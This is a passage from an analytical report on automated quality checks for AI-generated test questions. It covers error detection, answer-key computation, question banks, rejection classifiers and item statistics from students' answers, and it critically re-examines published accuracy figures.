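| Fuller definitions for GPT, better location of errors | 92% | 43 (91%) | 4 | 0 |

At every stage, the timeline's percentages are higher than those calculated from the counts, by more than seven points at the first stage and half a point at the last. The report doesn't explain the difference.

Adding GPT brought the largest gain, because it detected nearly all the errors that LanguageTool had missed. Better handwritten rules then let the tool handle eight more errors correctly. For example, if LanguageTool's correction changes a word's prefix to one on the curriculum's list, the tool now labels the mistake as a prefix error. The last five were gained by giving GPT fuller definitions with more examples and by quoting the words around each error. If a sentence uses "fair" three times, once by mistake for "fare",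 the correction "fair → fare" could refer to any of the three, but quoting "because the fair was" identifies the right one.

In January 2025 the government announced £1 million for 16 developers of AI marking and feedback tools, which would draw on a government-funded store of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and pupils' work. The press release, *AI teacher tools set to break down barriers to opportunity* (2025), reports feedback accuracy of up to 92% for tools trained on this store, compared with 67% for a language model given "no targeted data". It cites no source, but both figures match Faculty's timeline.

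If the figures come from that project, the release describes them wrongly. The system that scored 67% already combined LanguageTool, GPT and the coded curriculum. It had detected 45 of the 47 errors, so nearly all the later improvement came from labelling and locating errors better. Faculty achieved this by improving the rules and instructions, without training a model on new data. The figures also measure how well the tool found errors in single sentences, before it had written any feedback.

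The 92% is also a generous figure for the tool itself. It comes from the larger version of LanguageTool, which cost about £81 a month to host. Faculty recommended the £4-a-month version, which scored 88% with GPT-4. GPT had written the test sentences from the same coded curriculum that the tool used to label errors. Every sentence contained an error, so the test couldn't show how often the tool would flag correct writing. The report's sample output includes one such false flag, where GPT suggested a comma after "staring" in "staring at the ceiling".

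The tool did worse on longer texts. In 40 essays made by joining 20 of the test sentences, it missed 22% of the errors. Faculty also took 11 essays by pupils, corrected them by hand and inserted known errors. The tool missed 41% of those errors, so it correctly identified at most 59%. That figure is a better guide to classroom use than 92%, although a current model would probably miss fewer errors than the GPT-4 of early 2024.

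The tool also checks the reading level of its feedback using the Flesch-Kincaid score, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. Some teachers still found the feedback for pupils too hard because it used terms such as "fronted adverbials". The score can't account for which terms a class has learned.

The worksheets contain deliberate mistakes, which would complicate automatic proofreading. One worksheet asks pupils to correct a sentence that begins "have you ever wondered", with a small *h*. The grammar checker LanguageTool would flag the error, so the generator would have to mark deliberate mistakes for the checker to skip.

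### Rules for badly written questions

A test question can be free of language errors and still be badly written. *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (Moore, Costello and colleagues, 2024) describes SAQUET, a toolkit that looks for 19 flaws that can confuse students or give away the answer. A few lines of code can detect some of these flaws by comparing the lengths of the options, searching for "none of the above", or checking whether numerical options are in order. The last check would probably flag the question about the car's speed, whose options are listed as 75, 300, 148, 152. Few students would do worse because of that order, so not every flag should be treated as a serious defect.

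The researchers compared SAQUET with human experts on 271 questions in chemistry, statistics, computing, humanities and healthcare. For each flaw they give an F1 score, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the experts' flags and the tool's flags added together. The table works back from those scores to the number of questions:

| Flaw | How SAQUET looks for it | Questions the experts flagged | Of those, caught | Other questions flagged |
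|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest option is correct | Text patterns | 59 | 57 | 8 |
| Negative wording | Text patterns | 23 | 22 | 8 |
| "None of the above" | Text patterns | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Absolute terms, such as "never" | Word search, then GPT-4 | 25 | 14 | 7 |
| Ambiguous wording | Other language-processing tools | 40 | 19 | 34 |
| Implausible distractors | Other language-processing tools | 31 | 12 | 27 |
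| More than one correct answer | Language tools and GPT-4 | 12 | 10 | 54 |

Simple rules work well when the flaw is visible on the page. They do much worse when finding it takes knowledge of the subject or of how students think. The last row matters most, because a question with two correct answers can cost a good student a mark. SAQUET caught 10 of the 12 but flagged another 54 questions that the experts had passed, largely because GPT-4 couldn't reliably answer the questions itself. (The paper's discussion gives a total of 50 misjudged questions for this flaw, slightly fewer than its table implies.)

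Checking for even a visible pattern requires a definition and some context. For the chemistry and statistics questions, the experts flagged a long correct answer only if the next-longest option was less than about 80% of its length. In the other subjects, one extra character was enough. An underscore may mark a blank to fill in or be part of a line of code. Moore and Diana point out that an absolute term can be appropriate in a mathematical statement. For example, the angles of a flat triangle always add up to 180 degrees.

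SAQUET's overall accuracy doesn't show these differences between flaws. At 94.13%, it is barely higher than the 93.09% that a checker would score by flagging nothing. SAQUET caught roughly 265 of the 356 flaws that the experts found, but it also raised about 211 flags where the experts found no flaw. These extra flags lower its accuracy almost as much as the correct ones raise it.

Results for whole questions are more useful to a teacher. Under the rubric, a question with two or more flaws is unacceptable. SAQUET rejected 92 of the 103 questions that the experts found unacceptable, but also 56 of the 168 they found acceptable. It is therefore a reasonable way to choose which questions a person should read first, but using it to discard questions automatically would remove a third of the acceptable ones.

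An earlier study, *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods* (Moore, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), tested both methods on 200 student-written questions. The rules agreed with experts on 90.87% of decisions and GPT-4 on 78.89%. But the experts found only 323 flaws in 3,800 decisions, so a method that flagged nothing would have agreed with them on 91.5%. The rules' higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they were better at finding flaws.

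The rule-based method also used three language models, including GPT-4, to detect some of the harder flaws. When GPT-4 checked for every flaw by itself, it flagged an average of 4.2 per question, while the experts flagged 1.6. The researchers used one simple prompt with an early version of the model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem of finding writing flaws in questions. According to Moore and Diana, Gemini 2.5 Pro got an F1 score of 0.66 on questions used to test AI systems, but only 0.39 on educational questions.

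Fixing a flaw can also change what a question tests. In a small trial that Moore and Diana describe, Firoozi and colleagues combined six coded rules with rewriting by GPT-4o. Of 20 economics questions, 17 had no flaws afterward, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

### Computing the answer key

For questions with numerical answers, a program can do what SAQUET's GPT-4 step could not, and establish that exactly one option is correct. The most reliable method starts with a template, in which a person writes the question once and leaves the numbers blank:

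> A cyclist rides *d* km to the coast at *u* km/h and returns by the same road at *v* km/h. What is her average speed for the whole journey?

The program then takes four steps:

1. **Draw the numbers.** It picks values that make sense for a cyclist, such as speeds between 10 and 30 km/h. Suppose it draws *d* = 30, *u* = 12 and *v* = 20.
2. **Compute the key.** The ride out takes 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 hours and the ride back takes 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 hours. She covers 60 km in 4 hours, so the key is 15 km/h.
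3. **Compute the distractors from known mistakes.** A student who averages the two speeds gets 16. One who counts only the distance to the coast gets 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5, and one who adds the speeds gets 32.
4. **Test the options.** The program converts all four to the same unit, rounds them as students will see them, and checks that only one equals the key. If a distractor also equals it, the program draws new numbers.

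The last step is needed more often than one might expect. With speeds of 20 and 21 km/h, the key is 20.49 and the averaging mistake gives 20.50. To one decimal place, both options read 20.5, and a student who picks the wrong copy loses the mark. The gap between the two values is

(*u* − *v*)² ÷ (2 × (*u* + *v*))

which is tiny when the speeds are close. If both speeds are whole numbers from 10 to 30, about 18% of draws fail the test.

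None of the four steps uses a language model, and one careful review of the template covers every version it produces. A mistake in the template also affects every version. If the template's author entered the averaging formula as the key, the four options could still differ and pass the test, but the key would be wrong whenever the two speeds were unequal. A second calculation by another method would catch this, such as a simulation that moves the cyclist along the road second by second and divides the distance covered by the time taken.

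Computation can't tell whether the wording matches the code. Suppose a language model rewrites the question for variety:

> A cyclist rides for an hour at 12 km/h and then for an hour at 20 km/h. What is her average speed?

She now covers 32 km in two hours, so the correct answer is 16 km/h. The program still gives 15 as the key and 16 as a distractor, because it correctly computes the answer to the old question. Catching this error requires comparing the new sentence with the formula, which a person or another language model usually does.

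The program also cannot check whether the class has studied average speed, whether students make the mistakes behind the distractors, or whether two versions are equally hard, which only students' answers can show.

Equations need extra care because they can have several solutions. For *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, substitution confirms *x* = 2, but an answer key that gives only that solution is incomplete because *x* = 3 also works. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the completeness blind spot, since a checker that tests only the proposed answers can't detect a missing one. Testing a sample of additional values doesn't reliably fix this. In a run of 20 problems, Yin's checker did this and wrongly passed three answers because the samples missed the relevant value or gap.

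A program should check an answer key by solving the whole equation and comparing every solution with the key. SymPy, a free software library for exact algebra, can do this for many school equations. For a multiple-choice question, the program should also test every option, because more than one might be correct.

### When a language model changes the story

Online homework systems have long randomised the numbers in physics problems, but they generally can't put a problem in a new setting. Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, built a system that writes isomorphic problems, which test the same idea in the same way but have different stories and numbers. A chain of language models extracts the original questions, solves them, writes new versions and formats the result. The models can run code to check their calculations.

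The researchers started with 13 multiple-choice questions from a university mechanics course. In 19 successful runs, the system wrote 247 new ones, which the researchers then rated themselves:

| Share of new questions that … | All | Conceptual | Numerical, abstract | Numerical, with a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| could be solved as written | 89% | 76% | 100% | 92% |
| had no physics errors | 94% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
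| kept the logic of the distractors | 59% | 68% | 67% | 47% |
| used a new scenario | 69% | 99% | 5% | 97% |

All the physics errors were in conceptual questions, which involve little that code can calculate. Computation may have helped with the other questions, but the study did not test a version without code, and conceptual questions may be harder to write. The 247 new questions are also less varied than they might appear, because one awkward original could affect 19 of them.

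Even where the physics was right, the wrong options often weren't based on the mistakes the originals targeted. A template avoids this because it computes each wrong option from a named mistake.

Rounding led to a wrong key in one of the faulty questions. A drone detects a signal 4 megametres away in one direction and 7 megametres away in a perpendicular direction. The distance is √(4² + 7²) = √65, or about 8.06. The options were 11, 8, 7 and "none of the above", and the system marked "none of the above" as correct because 8.06 isn't exactly 8. Wu and Ismaili judged 8 to be correct.

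A checker would have flagged the faulty answer key if it rounded its result to the precision of the options, but not if it tested for exact equality. A text search for "none of the above", which is one of the 19 flaws SAQUET checks for, would also have flagged the question.

### What computation adds to a strong model

Adding a calculator to a language model can make its answers worse. Yin built an agent that split each maths problem into parts, solved them, checked the work with SymPy and combined the results. In three runs on the same 20 problems, it solved 16, 15 and 13. The same kind of model used alone solved all 20 every time.

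The SymPy checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, and Yin traces the failures mainly to how the language model split up the problems. If the model gave the checker the wrong part to verify, the checker could correctly approve a step that didn't answer the question. In other cases the parts were right, but the model changed the answer when it combined them, after the individual steps had been checked.

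The plain model scored perfectly, so the trial can't rule out that checking improves accuracy in other cases. The trial was also small, used one family of models, and tested a single design. Yin suggests that the real benefit of checking is reporting errors, but didn't measure how many flags were correct or what problems the false ones would cause.

Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) found in *SymCode* that computation helped on harder problems. They had language models write each solution as a SymPy program, run it and correct any errors the computer reported. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model from 51.7% with the best written-out method to 65.0%. On MATH-500, a generally easier set, the same model scored 91.4% with code and 93.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The researchers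 chose small and mid-sized models, so the gain on hard problems may not carry over to the strongest ones.

In the same study, when GPT-5-nano solved AIME problems without code, 41% of its mistakes were slips in arithmetic and 34% were faulty logic. With code, 56% came from misreading the problem and 31% from using SymPy incorrectly. A program written from a misreading of the problem can't catch that misreading. As models make fewer slips in arithmetic, misreadings will probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

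A hypothetical example shows how this affects the use of a computed check. Suppose a strong model writes 10,000 maths questions and 0.5% of the keys, or 50, are wrong. A second model turns each question into a program and misreads 2% of them. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the results are:

| | Program is right | Program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key is right (9,950) | 9,751 | 199 |
| Key is wrong (50) | 49 | 1 |

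If the school replaced every key with the program's answer, it would have 200 wrong keys instead of 50. If it only flagged disagreements, a person would review about 248 questions and find 49 of the 50 wrong keys. About four flags in five would be false, but this is still far less work than reviewing all 10,000 questions. If both models misread the same questions, more wrong keys would get through.

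A template avoids the second model's misreadings, as long as nobody rewrites the question afterwards. A teacher who needs 30 versions of the cyclist problem can check one formula and one sentence, then use the program to generate the versions. A template doesn't help with a history question or an explanation of photosynthesis, where there is nothing to calculate.

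## How can a bank of tested questions be used to check new ones?

A bank of tested questions can help check arithmetic as well as subjects like history and reading, where answers can't be calculated. Each question has a record of what reviewers decided about it and how students answered it. A checker can look up the bank question most like a new one, and a publisher can build new questions from tested ones. Mixing old questions into a new batch shows how often the checker is wrong, and reviewers' past decisions can be used to train a classifier to predict which questions they would reject.

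### How a question gets into the bank

Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 4 Test Design* describes how one large bank grows. Smarter Balanced is a consortium of American states that share tests in English and maths, and its pool for 2022–23 held 18,347 questions. A new question goes through four stages:

1. Teachers or contractors write it to a specification, which sets out the skill it should test and what would count as evidence of that skill.
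2. Panels of teachers check its content, level and answer key, and look for anything that would put some students at a disadvantage. They revise or remove questions that fail.
3. Students try it. The testing software places two new maths questions, or three or four new English ones, among the established questions in each student's test.
4. The consortium analyses the answers. It puts some questions into use, rejects others, and sends doubtful ones to teachers, who look for a flaw that would explain the numbers.

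The California Department of Education lists a similar sequence for one of its tests, in which ETS conducts four separate reviews of a question before the state and its teachers see it.

*Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) describes a large American testing programme that rejects a question without discussion if fewer than 3% of students get it right, or if choosing one of the wrong answers correlates more strongly with a high total score than choosing the correct one does.

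A question can also leave the bank after years of use, because too many students have seen it or because it has become easier or harder over time. *Analyzing Examinee Comments using DistilBERT and Machine Learning to Ensure Quality Control* (2025) describes the usual routine, in which statistics flag a question, experts review it, and the test's developers remove it if the experts find a problem. The statistics don't show what is wrong, so the paper suggests also collecting candidates' comments during the exam.

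These methods need data from many students. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a Chinese bank of 2,815 medical questions whose statistics come from more than 40,000 students. A single school couldn't collect that much data, so it would have to borrow or license a bank.

### What the record adds to a model's opinion

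A language model has to guess from a question's text how a class would do on it. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) measured how good those guesses are, using 3,395 maths problems from ASSISTments, an online practice platform, and 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students.

Four open models compared problems in pairs, and the best picked the harder problem 68.6% of the time. When asked which problem better separated stronger from weaker students, all four did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best scored 46.9%. The models named the most popular wrong answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% by chance. The largest model had 120 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better.

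*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that attempts to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions from their text have also had limited success. In a paper on large-scale testing, the Center for Assessment (2026) concludes that AI can add to data from students but can't replace it. A bank's statistics therefore provide evidence about a new question that a second language model would not, as long as the bank holds a similar enough question.

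### Finding the closest tested question

Suppose a model writes "A train travels 240 km in 3 hours. What is its average speed?" and records the answer as 720 km/h. The bank contains the question about the car that travels 150 km in 2 hours. A check by matching would go like this:

1. The software narrows the bank to the right subject and year group, then retrieves the five closest questions by words, by meaning or both.
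2. A person or a language model decides which of the five, if any, calls for the same method.
3. A program applies that question's worked solution to the new numbers. Distance divided by time gives 240 ÷ 3 = 80, so the key of 720 is wrong.
4. The software compares the new distractors with the old ones and uses the old question's difficulty as a rough forecast of the new one's level.

The second step is easy to skip or get wrong. "What is 20% of 50?" and "50 is 20% of what?" contain the same words, but the answers are 10 and 250. A checker that went straight from the search to the comparison would flag a correct answer key as wrong. Questions that share few words can also have the same solution, as with the question about how fast Amina cycled and the one about the car.

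History questions are harder still to check. They usually have no method to carry over from one question to another, so the bank helps with the answer key only if it has a question about the same fact. No published trial appears to have compared a new question's answer key with the most similar question in a bank, so the error rate of this check is unknown.

The same search can detect near-copies. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025) lists cosine similarity cut-offs from earlier work. At 0.90 or more, it advises treating a pair as a possible leak or clone and removing or rewriting at least one of the questions. Below 0.30, it lists no security concern. Similarity scores depend on how the software turns text into a list of numbers. Using word counts would put the two percentage questions well above 0.90, so a person should review each flagged pair before deleting anything.

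Copied questions are common in real collections. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) extracted 629,343 questions from Taiwanese exam papers and found that 265,736 of them, or 42%, were reprints from earlier years.

#### Which measure of similarity?

*A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (Huang, Zhang and Chang, 2026) compares three ways of scoring how similar two test items are. The first is BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts shared runs of words. The second is cosine similarity, calculated from the items' word counts. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 rated each pair on format, sentence structure, vocabulary, theme, meaning and tone, with the BLEU or cosine scores supplied as extra information.

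The researchers needed an outside standard, and used people's answers. If two items overlap in their wording or setting, answers to them may go together more than the trait being measured would explain. The leftover link is called a residual correlation. Across 36 items and 35,278 people, the rank correlation between the residuals and each similarity score was:

| Measure | Correlation with the residuals |
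|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.10 |
| Word-count cosine | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 |

The language model clearly did better, but the items came from a questionnaire about romantic relationships, with statements such as "I am nervous when partners get too close to me". School questions have right answers and much more varied content. The questionnaire also covers two traits, anxiety and avoidance, while the analysis seems to have fitted only one. Some of the leftover correlation may therefore come from pairs that measure the same trait, and Claude's ratings may reflect shared traits as well as similar wording. This would help with matching, where the aim is to find a question that tests the same thing, but would be less useful for detecting copies.

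Thirty-six items make only 630 pairs, but comparing one new question with a bank of 10,000 would take 10,000 ratings. To limit the cost, it is more realistic to run an inexpensive search and then have a language model judge the first five results. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study of content alignment in which the right match was among the top five 95% of the time, though matching one question to another may be harder or easier.

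### Building a new question from a tested one

A publisher can avoid some of this searching by starting from a bank question and changing only its surface details. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (von Davier, 2026) traces this idea to work from around 2000 that used templates to produce families of questions with predictable statistics.

Someone first picks a question that performed well and marks what may change, such as the names, the objects and the setting. The method, the kind of numbers and the mistakes behind the wrong options stay fixed. A template or a language model fills in the marked parts, and a program recalculates the correct answer and the wrong options. The reviewer can then compare the new question with the original, which is easier than judging a new question on its own.

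It is hard to decide which changes to a question are only superficial. Huang and colleagues discuss the sum 2 + 2, which can be rewritten as a story about a boy who gets two dollars from each parent. The arithmetic is the same, but the child now has to read. Changing the numbers can also matter. Finding the speed for 150 km in 1.6 hours takes the same formula as for 150 km in 2 hours, but the division is harder.

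Changing a question's context can change what students assume. *Examining the role of context in statistical literacy outcomes*, a 2022 study, rewrote statistics questions so that only the context differed. After experts reviewed them, the researchers substantially reworded two questions whose contexts had two possible outcomes, because students might assume the outcomes were equally likely. For example, students might easily assume this about whether a newborn is a boy or a girl, but mostly wouldn't about whether someone passes a driving test.

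Language models introduce errors of their own, such as losing the logic behind the wrong answer options in Wu and Ismaili's physics questions. The original question's difficulty is therefore only a prediction of the new one's, and students' answers have to confirm it. The software should also record which question each new one was derived from. Otherwise the near-copy detector will flag every derived question, and a test might include both versions.

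### Testing the checker with known questions

You can learn very little about a checker's mistakes from its pass rate. *VeriMath* (2026) describes a system that writes maths exam questions and verifies them automatically. The verifier accepted 94.0% of the questions, but only about 56% passed a blind review by mathematics educators. The educators reviewed only 83 questions, and they also judged level and clarity, so mathematical errors don't explain the whole gap.

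Bank questions can expose such a gap before a school relies on the checker. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 new questions to check. It adds 100 bank questions with good reviews and good statistics, and 50 that reviewers rejected for a fault visible in the question itself. It puts everything in the same format, removes the bank's labels and shuffles the batch. The formatting matters, as the missing graphs in the SAT comparison showed. After the run, the publisher pulls out the 150 known questions and counts:

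| | Flagged | Passed | Error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (50) | 40 | 10 | False acceptance: 20% | 11% to 33% |
| Sound (100) | 8 | 92 | False rejection: 8% | 4% to 15% |

The numbers are invented, but the ranges follow from them. They use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage:

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

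Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 50, the range is 0.11 to 0.33.

*VIRA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on tutoring videos, uses the same formula for a different purpose. Experts audited 360 of its questions, and the paper reports a range of 0.4% to 2.8% for the share still defective, which corresponds to four bad questions. Another 16 needed revision. Counting those as defective would raise the share from about 1% to nearly 6%, so a publisher should decide what counts as a fault before starting an audit.

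#### From the known questions to the new ones

Suppose the checker also flags 152 of the 1,000 new questions. If *F* is the share flagged, *S* the share of faulty questions it catches and *R* its false rejection rate, the estimated share of new questions that are faulty is

(*F* − *R*) ÷ (*S* − *R*) = (0.152 − 0.08) ÷ (0.80 − 0.08) = 0.10

About 100 of the new questions are therefore faulty. The checker caught 80 of them and passed the other 20, and it also flagged 72 sound questions. About 2.4% of the 848 questions it passed are faulty.

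On the known questions, a third of which were deliberately made faulty, 83% of the flags are right, compared with only 53% on new questions. A publisher can apply the two error rates measured on the known questions to new ones, but not the share of flags that are right.

The estimate of 20 missed questions has a wide margin of error. If the checker catches only 67% of faults and wrongly flags 4% of sound questions, about 176 of the new questions are faulty and it has missed 58 of them. If it catches 89% and wrongly flags 15%, it has missed almost none. The two error rates are unlikely to both be at the ends of their ranges, but 150 known questions are too few for a firm figure. Using four times as many would roughly halve the ranges, to 15–26% for false acceptance and 6–11% for false rejection.

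Splitting the results by type of fault makes the problem worse. If ten of the 50 faulty questions have wrong keys, a checker that catches eight of those ten could have a true catch rate for wrong keys anywhere from 49% to 94%. It may be better to test one serious fault properly, such as wrong keys, which are easy to plant because a program can mark a different option as correct in a sound question.

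Questions that teachers wrote and reviewers rejected years ago may also have quite different faults from the ones a generator writes. Von Davier proposes logging every generated question with the model version, the checks it passed or failed and the final decision. This design is untested, but a publisher that kept such a log would gradually collect faulty questions from its own generator.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, already checks its human reviewers in a similar way. Its English test uses AI-written questions, which go through automatic filters, then expert editing and fact-checking, then a fairness review by two or three people. According to its technical manual (Duolingo, 2025), reviewers regularly receive training items mixed in with their normal work, so that the company can monitor their consistency and correct them. The same method should work on software with less effort,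 because a program can recheck 150 questions every time somebody updates the model.

### Learning from past rejections

Maeda and Lu trained a classifier to predict what a testing programme would decide. They had 52,759 English and maths questions for grades 3 to 11 (ages eight to seventeen, roughly), of which the programme had permanently rejected 34%. The classifier works in three steps:

1. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, reads a question along with its subject, grade and curriculum standard, and writes two sentences of criticism or praise.
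2. One copy of the text-reading model DeBERTa processes the question. A second copy processes the critique.
3. A small additional network combines the two results into a probability of rejection.

Only the first step uses a model that generates text. The researchers trained the classifier on about 80% of the questions, tested it on about 10%, and used the rest for tuning.

| Version | Rejected questions caught | Accepted questions passed |
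|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone, asked to accept or reject | 17% | 83% |
| Classifier, question text only | 56% | 82% |
| Classifier, text and critique | 64% | 81% |
| The same, maths | 77% | 79% |
| The same, English | 49% | 83% |

Qwen flagged 17% of the questions in each group, so its own verdicts were no better than chance, but its critiques still improved the classifier. The critiques may contain useful criticism, or they may help only because they include the grade and curriculum standard, which the text-only version never received. Giving the classifier those details directly would show how much the critiques add beyond that.

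The classifier normally flags a question when the probability of rejection reaches 0.5. Maeda and Lu suggest lowering this to 0.25 for AI-written questions, because replacing a discarded question costs less than reviewing a bad one. On 1,000 questions with the same share of rejections, their rates give:

| | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected questions caught | 218 | 306 |
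| Rejected questions missed | 122 | 34 |
| Accepted questions flagged | 125 | 383 |
| Accepted questions passed | 535 | 277 |
| Share of passed questions that the programme had rejected | 19% | 11% |

The lower cut-off discards more than half of the good questions, and 69% of them in English. That could suit a publisher who can generate thousands more overnight, but it may also remove whole types of question that happen to look risky.

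#### What the classifier has learned

The share of rejected questions that the classifier caught varied with the reason for rejection: 75% of those the programme had abandoned, 66% of those with statistical problems, and 27% of those with problems of bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. "Abandoned" means that the programme never found a place for the question in an exam, often because it was a spare in a set about one reading passage. Some of these questions have nothing wrong with them, so the decision that the classifier predicted best may have little to do with quality.

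The low figure for bias is a better reason for caution. Most of those questions were in English, where the problem may lie in the reading passage, and the researchers had left passages out. The researchers also suggest that such judgements need cultural knowledge that is hard to get from a question's text. These figures rest on few cases, because only 19% of the rejected test questions, roughly 340, had a usable reason on file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped sort the reviewers' comments into categories, with manual corrections.

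Critiques helped most with content problems in maths, where the share caught rose by 33 percentage points. The classifier also tended to flag harder questions, which is sensible up to a point, but a question written to challenge strong students is not faulty just because it is hard.

Maeda and Lu say they know of no earlier study that evaluated questions automatically by predicting whether they would be accepted or rejected. But *UnibucLLM* (2024) describes at least a close precedent, the 2020 work by Yaneva and colleagues on predicting which medical questions would make it into the final exam. Duolingo also uses its reviewers' past fairness ratings to improve its automatic flagging.

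Another approach produces rules that people can read. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 compared questions with their recorded difficulty and wrote guidelines for telling hard questions from easy ones. Other models then applied these guidelines. An expert can dispute a written guideline much more easily than a classifier's parameters.

A publisher that trains a classifier on its own bank should remove near-copies first. If one version of a question is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising the question. The publisher should also test the classifier on AI-written questions, because Maeda and Lu tested theirs only on the programme's own bank.

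The researchers also left the answer keys out of the data, so the classifier gives a question the same score whether its key is right or wrong.

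## What do students' answers show that reading a question cannot?

Students' answers can reveal a wrong answer key even when a classifier has missed it. They also show which wrong options students choose, how long a question takes, and whether the students who get it right are the ones who know the subject.

Testing organisations collect this evidence by field testing (or pretesting) new questions. Smarter Balanced, for example, places them among established ones. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) develops a multiple-choice exam for American lawyers. It typically mixes 25 unscored questions with 175 scored ones that have already passed a field test, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

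### The formula behind the statistics

The formula that large programmes use for calibration usually comes from item response theory. Its two-parameter version is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

- *P* is the chance that a particular student answers a particular question correctly.
- *θ* (theta) is the student's ability. The average student usually has an ability of 0, and most students fall between −2 and 2.
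- *b* is the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance.
- *a* is its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance rises with ability around that point.
- exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets.

In this example, a weaker student has an ability of −1 and a stronger one has an ability of 1. Question A has a discrimination of 1.5, question B has a discrimination of 0.5, and both have a difficulty of 0. The stronger student's chance of answering question A correctly is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 1 ÷ 1.22, or 82%.

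| | Weaker student (*θ* = −1) | Stronger student (*θ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Question A (*a* = 1.5, *b* = 0) | 18% | 82% |
| Question B (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0) | 38% | 62% |

In a class made up equally of these two kinds of student, half would get each question right, so a teacher who saw only the percentage correct could not tell the questions apart. But question B is much less useful for identifying who knows the subject. If question A had a difficulty of 1 instead of 0, the weaker student's chance of getting it right would fall to 5% and the stronger student's to 50%. If its discrimination were negative, the stronger student would be more likely than the weaker one to get it wrong.

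The formula does not account for guessing. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) uses a version with a third parameter, *c*, for the chance of guessing correctly. If *c* is 0.25, the weaker student's chance of answering question A correctly rises from 18% to 39%.

### Putting new questions on an old scale

If 70% of a class gets a new question right, the question may be easy or the class may be strong. Students' answers to already calibrated questions in the same test can show which is true.

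Suppose the class also answers some old questions with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and gets 73% of them right. For simplicity, we assume all the students are equally able. The formula gives 73% when ability is 1.0, so this is a strong class. If the new question also has a discrimination of 1, a success rate of 70% means that the students' ability is 0.85 above its difficulty. Its difficulty is therefore 0.15, slightly harder than the old questions. If we had assumed an average class, with an ability of 0, we would have estimated the difficulty at −0.85 and wrongly concluded that the question was easy.

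In practice, software estimates each student's ability and the new question's discrimination. The old questions have to stay exactly as they were, because an edit could change their difficulty.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual guideline for the two-parameter formula as about 500 test takers. It also cites simulations in which 50 to 100 were enough, provided the test had at least 25 questions and none separated stronger students from weaker ones very sharply. Even estimating the percentage of students who get a question right takes a fair number of answers. If half get it right, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 answers, 10 with 100 and 4 with 500.

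If each student's test has room for two new questions, collecting 500 answers to each of 100 new questions takes 25,000 students.

### A test with 45 students

Wróblewska and colleagues' own trial was much smaller. GPT-4o wrote 22 questions for a university course on natural language processing (how computers handle text), using snippets the lecturer chose. Three experts checked the questions, found them reasonable and changed nothing. When 45 students took the test, they all gave the same answer to each of five questions, so only the other 17 could reveal differences between students.

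The paper reports strong discrimination, with an average of 0.75. But its results table gives negative values for 10 of the 17 questions, and the table's average is −0.13. If these values are correct, the more able students did worse than the less able ones on most of the questions.

The figures may have a less alarming explanation. The students also gave each question one to five stars, and the researchers analysed the answers and stars together, as if both reflected a single trait. That trait may be mostly how generous a student is with stars, in which case the figures are a poor measure of subject knowledge. With 45 students, chance could also explain much of the result. The trial didn't include a human-written test for comparison, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that generated tests match human ones.

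Students' choices among the wrong options can also show how plausible those options are, and they are better evidence of this than anyone's opinion. *Tell Me Who Your Students Are* (2025) compares human-written questions with questions from ChatGPT and from AnaQuest, a system that gives the model hints about what students misunderstand. Students found ChatGPT's wrong options easier to rule out, while AnaQuest's were more like the human ones.

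### Are variants of a question equally hard?

Some courses give each student a different version of the same problem, which is fair only if the versions are equally hard. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, tested whether they were in a university physics course. They wrote banks of isomorphic problems using a language model that could run code, and at least one physics lecturer reviewed each bank. They then used 20 banks in three exams for a class of more than 220 students, giving each student one random problem from each bank. Students could practise on the banks beforehand.

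For each bank, the researchers calculated the probability that differences as large as those observed would arise by chance if all its problems were equally hard. They called the bank uneven if that probability was 5% or less. Fifteen of the 20 banks (75%) counted as even.

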